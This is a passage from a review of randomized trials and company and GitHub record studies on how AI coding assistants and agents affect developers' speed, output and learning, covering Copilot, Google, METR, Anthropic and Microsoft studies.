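Randomized trials of AI tools have reported separate results for beginners and experienced developers. Because chance decides who gets the tool, a difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from the tool. Most of the trials tested autocomplete and chat tools between 2022 and 2024, before agents arrived, so their estimates of the gains are out of date. The trials are still the best evidence on why some developers gain more than others.

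### A web server written by freelancers

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the public, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment on AI and professional programming, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. They hired 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server had to return a requested file if it existed and the right error code otherwise. Participants were finished when their program passed 12 automatic tests, which they could see but not change. They earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The researchers randomly gave 45 people Copilot. The other 50 could use anything except Copilot, including web searches.

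Those who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those who finished without it. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) is 21% to 89%. Copilot users worked about 2.3 times as fast, which is within the range of speedups from earlier tools, but the interval runs from 1.3 to 9 times.

The task suited Copilot because it was short, came with its own tests, and didn't require understanding an existing system. The comparison of times covers only the 35 people in each group who finished. Participants were given Copilot at random, but more people gave up without it, so the two groups of finishers may have differed in other ways.

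Less experienced developers seemed to gain more. Each extra year of experience cut the time saved by about 8 minutes, though chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about 6% of the time. People aged 25 to 44 and people who programmed for more hours a day also saved more time. Peng and colleagues concluded that Copilot might help people move into programming from other careers. But they looked at eight characteristics of only 70 people, so these findings are tentative at best.

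### Three company trials

The largest trials took place at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture, and an anonymous Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies ran them to decide whether to adopt Copilot and shared the data with researchers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. The intervals in the table are based on their standard errors.

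| Company | Trial period | Developers analyzed | Extra pull requests among users | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | July to Dec 2023 | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% |
| All three | | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% |

The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise trials. Microsoft's trial has about 64% of the weight, and the manufacturer's, which had the most developers, has only 6%. The manufacturer gave everyone Copilot within six weeks, which left little time to compare people with and without it.

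The freelancers' 55.8% saving in time per task is equivalent to doing 126% more tasks in the same time, much more than the 26% increase that Cui and colleagues found at companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, understates this drop when it says the company trials roughly halved the freelancers' result, because it compares time saved per task with the increase in tasks completed. Cui and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Copilot suits some real tasks less well, and coding is only part of a developer's job, so the time it saves may not all go into more code.

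Many developers who could have used Copilot didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. In April the company gave everyone access because developers in the comparison group were asking for it. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried it.

Cui and colleagues therefore had to work out the effect of using Copilot from the effect of being offered it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%. They assumed it had no effect on people who never used Copilot, so the whole increase came from those who did. Users made up about 18% of the group on average during those weeks, so their average gain must have been about 22%. The 26% in the table comes from a refined version of this calculation, which also uses later weeks and gives more weight to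 periods when the two groups' use differed most. It applies to people whom the offer persuaded to try Copilot, who may have had more to gain than the others. A manager who offered Copilot to everyone could have expected a gain closer to 3.9%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Accenture abandoned a second trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Adding the trial's incomplete data lowers the combined estimate to 21%. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the changes that Copilot users submitted, but at Accenture the success rate of builds, which turn source code into a runnable program, fell by about 17%.

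The same data show why random assignment matters. Cui and colleagues also compared developers before and after they adopted Copilot with developers who had not adopted it, regardless of whether early access had been assigned at random. That method gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, far below the randomized estimate, and 53% at Accenture, far above it. Some of the gap is noise, but developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as their workload changes.

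### Newer and older staff at Microsoft

Only Microsoft supplied data on how long developers had worked there and how senior they were. Cui and colleagues split them at the median time with the company, which was between two and four years. With Copilot, the newer half completed 39% more pull requests and the longer-serving half 13% more. Junior developers gained 40% and senior ones 7%. Commits and builds showed the same pattern. The gaps between the groups are not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce pull-request gaps this large 21% of the time for length of service and 13% for seniority.

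The evidence is clearer for the effect of being offered Copilot, whether or not developers used it. Pull requests rose by 13% among junior developers who were offered it and fell by 8% among senior ones, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this comparison combines how many people used the tool with how much it helped them, and newer staff were more likely both to try it (82% against 72%) and to keep using it. People new to Microsoft were also not necessarily new to programming, since an engineer who joined after 15 years elsewhere would count among the newer half.

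### A trial at Google

Google ran its own trial in June and July 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, wanted a task closer to real work than the freelancers' web server. They gave 96 Google engineers a half-finished change covering ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to add a service that recorded messages from a made-up product. The engineers had to find their way around unfamiliar code and Google's internal systems, edit the code and get all the tests to pass. Half could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new place, and made edits described in ordinary language. The other half had to switch these features off.

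Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%. The confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the adjusted estimate is not statistically significant, although the unadjusted difference between the two groups is. Another reason for caution is that Google was testing its own tools.

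Seniority made no detectable difference to the gain. The estimated gain was slightly larger for senior engineers, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 70% of the time. A trial of 96 people was unlikely to settle the question. It could barely detect the overall gain, and comparing the gains of two halves of a group involves about twice as much error as measuring the gain of the whole group. Every participant had worked at Google for at least a year, so the trial had no real beginners.

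The results of other trials vary just as widely. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 16 estimates of the effect on programmers' productivity. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. A gain of that size would put the average programmer with AI ahead of about 63% of programmers without it. But the true effect seems to differ greatly between settings. If the effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, AI would slow programmers down in about a quarter of settings. The research organization METR reported such a slowdown in 2025 among experienced developers working on their own projects.

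### Why beginners might gain most

The usual explanation is that the tools supply common patterns that experts already know. To write the web server, a programmer has to know how a web request is laid out, which error code means that a file is missing, and how to read a file in JavaScript. An experienced web developer types most of this from memory, while a beginner has to look it up, try it and correct it. Copilot was trained on public code, which contains many examples of these patterns.

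Suppose a beginner spends 60 minutes finding and writing the standard parts of a program, and an expert spends 10. Both then need 30 minutes to decide how the program should work and to check it. If a tool cuts the time for the standard parts by 80%, the beginner's total falls from 90 minutes to 42 and the expert's from 40 to 32. The beginner saves 53% and the expert 20%, although both get the same percentage cut on the standard parts. The expert is still faster, but by 10 minutes instead of 50.

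A pilot for a later trial gives this explanation some support. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 20 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant were clearly faster, but screen recordings showed that several people without it were stuck on ordinary Python, such as how to format text, rather than on the new library. In the main trial, they gave everyone hints on these points, and the AI group's lead shrank to about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. So the tool saved little time once everyone had the common patterns, although the pilot was too small to be sure.

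Customer support shows a similar pattern. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), an AI assistant raised the productivity of support staff by 14% to 15% on average and that of novices by 34%. Shen and Tamkin, however, report that advice from an AI model improved the results of stronger small businesses in Kenya and worsened those of weaker ones. The owners of the weaker businesses may have been less able to tell which advice to follow.

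Programming requires that skill too, because somebody has to judge whether the suggested code is right. Paradis and colleagues think this may be why the Google trial showed no advantage for junior engineers. Their tools required a lot of checking and editing, and the task depended on a large, complicated system. If they are right, beginners would gain most on self-contained tasks with familiar solutions, and experienced developers on tasks where a plausible suggestion can be wrong for company-specific reasons. The trials fit this account, but none varied the type of task to test it.

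Less productive developers at Microsoft accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions, while more productive developers accepted 24.2%. The less productive developers may have found the suggestions more useful, or they may have been less able to spot the bad ones.

### Whether beginners learn

An AI assistant that supplies what a beginner doesn't know might also teach it. Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* describes a study of 187,000 developers on GitHub, some of whom had free access to Copilot. Access increased the number of programming languages they had worked in by nearly 22% relative to the starting level. But this was not a randomized trial, because GitHub gave free access to people working on popular projects. A developer can also produce code in a new language without learning much of it.

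Shen and Tamkin's main trial tested learning directly. They chose Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, because it is not widely known and involves ideas unfamiliar to most Python programmers. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to print a message every second while other parts of the program kept running, and the other was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, as they had known they would.

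The AI group scored 50% on the quiz and the group without AI scored 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, whereas everyone with AI finished it.

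More than half of the participants reported at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The trial shows that AI can hinder fairly experienced developers when they learn something new. In every experience group, people with AI scored lower on average, but the groups were too small to show whether beginners lose more.

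How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
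| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and took about 23 minutes, compared with about 25 for that group. So people may be able to use AI without learning less, and even save a little time. But the researchers did not randomly assign these patterns of use. Someone who asks follow-up questions may be more curious or better prepared, and might have scored well anyway. To find out whether the habit itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the assistant in different ways.

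### A trial with an agent

An agent leaves a developer less to write than a chat assistant does, and Anthropic expects agents to affect learning more. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*, with 54 computer science students. The students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. A randomly chosen half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

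The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. The agent group did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent group started from better code but did only slightly better at extending it. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. This last comparison is less reliable because the quality of the first versions was not randomly assigned.

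The agent also hid differences in skill in the finished games. Among students who used the chatbot, those who had scored higher on a web programming quiz before the task built better games. Among students who used the agent, those with low scores built games as good as those with high scores did, as the discontinuity view predicts, but they did worse on questions about their code.

Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who let them all through, but less, on average, than the chatbot group. Most students knew they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway, and one asked why anybody should learn all this when AI can build it.

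Balepur and colleagues had no group working without AI because they thought they could not enforce a ban. Their agent ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model much weaker than those available now. A better model would probably make the first version more complete, but it would not by itself make anyone read the code. It might also make reading the code less necessary. The 20-minute extension task could not test that because the agent was unavailable during it.

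### What happens after the trial

Companies keep software for years, whereas most of these trials measured an hour or two of work. The company trials lasted longer, but they counted pull requests and did not check how easy the code was to change a year later. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use these tools and found that most also dealt with immediate productivity or a single task rather than long-term maintenance.

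Longer trials are also becoming harder to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, even after a warning, and the researchers had to switch to a platform that allowed screen recording. By April 2023 Microsoft's comparison group was already asking for Copilot. Developers who now use agents every day would be even less willing to give them up.

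Effects on careers are even harder to measure. A trial inside a company compares people who already have jobs there, so it can't show whether the company will hire fewer juniors next year. A quiz taken minutes after a task can't show whether developers who rely on AI catch up later or fall further behind with each new library. To find out, a company could randomly assign new recruits to different rules about using AI for their first year, then compare how well they repair a system they have worked on. It would have to accept slower work from some of them and keep them long enough to see the result.

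## Trials with experienced developers on their own projects

The trials that timed developers with AI assistants mostly gave them short tasks in code they had never seen, but many experienced developers spend years on one system. Researchers at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, tested AI in that setting and found that it slowed developers down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

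### How the trial worked

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. Cui and colleagues had counted pull requests, a number that can rise simply because people cut their work into smaller pieces. METR's developers had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so access to AI could not affect how they divided the work.

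On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor, including its agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the best available. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete. They recorded their screens, submitted each change for the project's usual review, and reported their total working time, including time spent on any corrections the reviewer asked for.

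They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Because the tasks varied a lot in size, Becker and colleagues used each developer's forecast of the time needed without AI as a measure of difficulty. They fitted the equation

log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The ratio of time with AI to time without it, for tasks of equal difficulty, is then *e*^*b*. It came to 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the coin toss happened to give AI slightly harder tasks, which the equation corrects for.

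Judging by the amount of code they wrote, developers would have seemed more productive with AI. Relative to the forecast size of the tasks, they wrote 47% more code when they could use it, although chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 16% of the time.

### Felt and measured speed

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid them for accuracy.

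| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but misjudged the effect of AI even after using it for weeks.

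This mistake may help explain the slowdown. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Those who thought it was helping had no reason to stop.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

The researchers considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five: overoptimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the tools, and unwritten knowledge about the projects. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

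The data give some support to familiarity as an explanation for the slowdown, which was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experts and on those they could do from memory. AI helped some developers with things they didn't know. One had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer makes a commit, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. This fits the usual explanation for beginners' larger gains in other trials, that AI supplies knowledge they lack.

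The projects' high standards also meant that generated code took more work to use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In a separate preliminary test, METR found that agents working alone could often get the core of such a task right but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project required. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, and found it very hard to explain that kind of thing to the model.

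To see where the time went, the researchers analyzed 84 hours of screen recordings, labeling what developers were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output, and doing nothing visible on the screen.

The slowdown isn't explained by developers misreporting their times or using AI when they weren't allowed to. Times taken from the recordings gave nearly the same slowdown as the times developers reported. Only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks without AI showed a developer using it. The small number of participants is a more serious limitation. The original interval for the slowdown starts at only 2%, and a calculation that allows for chance in who took part gives a somewhat wider interval.

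### A maintainer's account

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He completed 19 tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025, nine with AI and ten without. In retrospect, he was not surprised that working with AI had felt fast but been slow. On the tasks without AI, he coded without distractions in a system he knew well.

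He had expected to spend an hour writing many similar tests, but with AI the job took more than four. The agent had plenty of examples in neighboring folders but repeatedly failed to follow their conventions, so he had to check each test and refine his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, and then go wrong again. He wrote that making a game of getting the agent to do everything was more fun than typing repetitive code, but added, "I don't think it was faster."

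He was also surprised that the models were bad at implementing web standards, which are close to code written in formal English and so should suit a language model. Old versions of the standards seemed to interfere. Google's Gemini kept adding a numbered constant for a new feature because older features had such constants, although the standard did not include one. Comparing the models to a compiler would not lead anyone to expect this failure, since a compiler has no memory of earlier versions of a program.

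Denicola considered whether the coin toss had by chance given AI the tasks that turned out badly. He decided it had not, because his estimates had been wrong in both directions for tasks with and without AI. A bug he had expected to fix in 20 minutes without AI took six minutes.

### Did they need more practice?

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, thought the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is. Evidence for this came from Quentin Anthony, a doctoral student and the one participant then known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours, who was 38% faster with AI.

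Anthony did not think this was because he was a better developer. He said he used AI only for work it could reliably do, such as writing tests or explaining unfamiliar code, and not for the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. He also set himself time limits, because it is hard to give up on a model that seems close to the answer. He thought people could spend half an hour on social media while waiting for a 30-second reply, which may explain some of the idle time in the recordings.

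The rest of the data gave little support to the practice explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made no clear difference. After the paper came out, a second participant, whom AI had slowed down, reported more than 100 hours of Cursor experience before the trial. Counting that person's tasks in the group with more than 50 hours of experience cuts the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

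Denicola doubted that inexperience mattered much, because he found the agent easy to learn. He thought running many agents at once was more promising. If he had given all nine AI tasks to separate agents, one getting stuck for half an hour would not have mattered, because he would have been reviewing the others. METR's trial mostly tested one task at a time, so it couldn't measure that way of working.

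### The follow-up that broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The method was the same, but METR paid a different rate, $50 an hour.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
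|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are speedups, but both confidence intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as proof of a productivity gain. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, did not present it as proof either and called the data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI.

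In a survey by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that an agent could finish in two.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three, so all ten take 16.3 hours instead of 20, a saving of 18.5%. If the developer doesn't submit the three tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. The trial's data would not reveal the difference, because random assignment can only balance the tasks that developers submit.

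Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they dropped the hardest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Agents made the recorded times less reliable. A developer who starts an agent, does something unrelated for 40 minutes and then spends ten minutes checking the result could reasonably record ten minutes or 50.

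METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds on the real gain. It also thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much. The lower pay makes the refusals harder to interpret, since some people who declined the rules at $50 an hour might have accepted them at $150.

The results don't fit the explanations for the first slowdown well. If old, complicated projects were the main problem, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, because some of their projects were smaller and younger. Their estimated gain was lower. But the intervals overlap almost completely, and six of the original 16 developers did not return, so we can't conclude much from either comparison.

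In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, searched the published data for kinds of work where AI saved more time. TFD estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. The developers' forecasts therefore gave some indication of where AI would help, but the gain was modest even on their most promising tasks.

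TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing work by assuming that half the work was missing and that this half resembled the most favorable part of the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favored large gains, including the one-hour threshold, but the calculation could not account for tasks unlike any that people submitted. A task that takes two hours instead of 20 would be far outside its range.

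### Measuring without an AI-free group

One way around the refusals is to let everybody use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, or gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

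This effect is much larger than any in the earlier METR trials, and it comes from changing the model alone. It measures the gain over working with Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they were unaided, the total gain would be about 2.2 times. The task also suits agents, because a program's running time is easy to measure after every attempt. Still, the result makes it risky to apply findings from 2025 to current tools, particularly as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on related work.

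Surveys are easier to run than trials, but people can misjudge their own speed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable AI made their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the first trial measured a slowdown, though that trial covered a different group.

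METR gives several reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Estimating time saved from records of agents at work gave factors of 1.5 to 13 for seven METR employees, but METR (2026) treats these as a soft upper limit on their real gain.

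Some of the gap between speed and value may come from people honestly answering different questions. METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speedup on the tasks they choose now, and the gain in value. Suppose a developer used to fix four bugs in an eight-hour day. AI doesn't help with bugs, but it cuts the time to build a sales chart from nine hours to one. If the developer now builds the chart and spends the other seven hours on bugs, the day's work would have taken 16 hours without AI, a twofold speedup. But AI hasn't sped up the old tasks, and the gain in value may be close to zero, because the company gets a chart in place of half a bug fix.

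### What it means that developers refuse to work without AI

The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools. People turned down $50 an hour for work on projects they chose themselves, and the median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers the salary figure weak evidence because answers varied enormously and nobody had to give up the money.

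People can value a tool that doesn't make them faster. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down on average. Some said the work took less effort with it.

Developers' refusal to give up AI doesn't distinguish it from earlier tools. Few programmers today would agree to do half their work in assembly language, and that is consistent with compilers having enlarged the profession. But AI agents became hard to give up unusually fast, within about a year of their arrival, whereas some experienced programmers were still avoiding compilers years after Fortran's release. This supports the discontinuity view on the pace of change, but it isn't evidence about how many developers companies will need or whether beginners can replace experienced ones.

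Developers may also refuse to work without AI because they have become worse at working that way. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 as a reason to be careful with results from heavy users. If someone's unaided speed falls by a fifth while their speed with AI stays the same, a trial will record a larger benefit from AI even though the person works no faster with it than before. Ten developers did tasks without AI in both METR trials, so comparing their unaided work could begin to show whether this has happened, if the tasks were similar enough.

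## What company and repository records show about AI agents

METR struggled to find developers who would still do half their work without AI, but researchers can also study records of ordinary work. Companies know which engineers opened an agent on a given day and what code they merged, and public GitHub projects have similar records. METR plans to use more of this data. It noted in February 2026 that Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits on GitHub.

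Company and repository records can cover thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs for months. Their weakness is that people choose whether to use the tool, possibly just when their workload is rising. Researchers therefore have to estimate what adopters would have done without it, usually from the change among similar people who did not adopt. If adopters go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14 while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the tool is two extra pull requests a month. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

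### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents: Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers the rollout from January 5 to April 29, using data on tens of thousands of engineers. Microsoft's staff had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study measured what the new agents added to older AI tools.

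The researchers studied engineers who used either agent in the first week and had recently been merging code regularly. They divided a sample of engineers who never used the agents into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day. They fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout to predict the adopters' output from those ten averages, then used it to predict the next 115 days. The estimated effect is the gap between that prediction and what the adopters merged. A holiday or a company-wide deadline affects the ten groups too, so it mostly cancels out.

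Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop may be noise.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025. If the adopters had already been pulling ahead, the test should have shown a gain. It showed a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. The test can't rule out that the people who rushed to try agents in January also had new projects starting that month. This is more of a concern because adoption spread through teams. Engineers had more than three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI if over a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager were using it, and such colleagues may well share a project.

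A separate analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in their own weeks without any, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. This comparison rules out differences between people as the explanation, but not differences between weeks. For example, if an engineer merges one pull request and opens the agent every working day, the records show five pull requests and five days of use in a full week, and zero of both in a week of vacation. The agent would look very effective even if it didn't help at all. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that engineers may have had easier tasks in weeks of heavy use, so they don't treat the pattern as proof of cause. They point to an earlier study of Copilot that controlled for effort and still found gains.

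All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, and they say this may have influenced their design and interpretation. Their comparison of the two agents calls for the most caution. Engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, although developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code at the time. The researchers suggest that people may have used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's way of working better. Nobody assigned engineers to either tool, so the figures are a poor basis for choosing between them.

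A gain of 24% is modest by historical standards, but it comes on top of gains from earlier AI tools. If autocomplete raised output by 26%, as Cui and colleagues estimated across three companies, the combined gain would be about 56%. That is close to the 50% difference between the best and the poorest tools in the COCOMO II cost model. The calculation is rough, because it multiplies results from different groups of people and treats pull requests as a measure of whole projects.

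### Cursor's agent in companies

Suproteem Sarkar, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. Schulz summarized the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents* for Cursor, which has a stake in them. After the change, companies already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests than would be expected from the trend at companies that did not use it.

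Developers undid merged changes about as often as before. The average number of lines and files per pull request did not change significantly, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the comparison covered 24 companies with Cursor and only 8 without. One unusual company among the eight could change the estimate a lot, and companies that bought Cursor early may have been growing faster anyway.

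Sarkar also found, in data on 86,665 developers, that those with more experience accepted more of the agent's code. An additional 6.6 years of experience went with an acceptance rate about 6% higher, relative to the average. If the average developer accepted half of the agent's edits, one with 6.6 more years would have accepted about 53%. With Cursor's autocomplete, junior developers accepted more than experienced ones. More experienced developers were also somewhat more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of what it wrote.

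### What a merged pull request can measure

Counting merged pull requests has an important limitation, which became visible when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, 2026. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers on GitHub who had used the model in the three days before the ban. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Because the government forced the switch, the comparison mostly avoids the bias that arises when developers choose their own tools.

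Developers merged nearly the same share of their pull requests with or without Fable 5. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had the model, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the ban and 5.2 after access returned. Yet in METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, which is older than the model Hua's developers used during the ban.

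Part of the explanation is that the share of merged pull requests had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5, the developers who later used it already merged 93% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. On public GitHub, a merge often means only that a developer decided the work was finished. A stronger model might also lead people to take on harder tasks or check less, and a count of merges would miss both. Merges at a company such as Microsoft probably mean more, since colleagues usually have to approve them, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that counting merges favors small, frequent changes and may miss declines in quality.

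### Gains that faded in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects over a longer period. It compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that never did. Half had three contributors or fewer.

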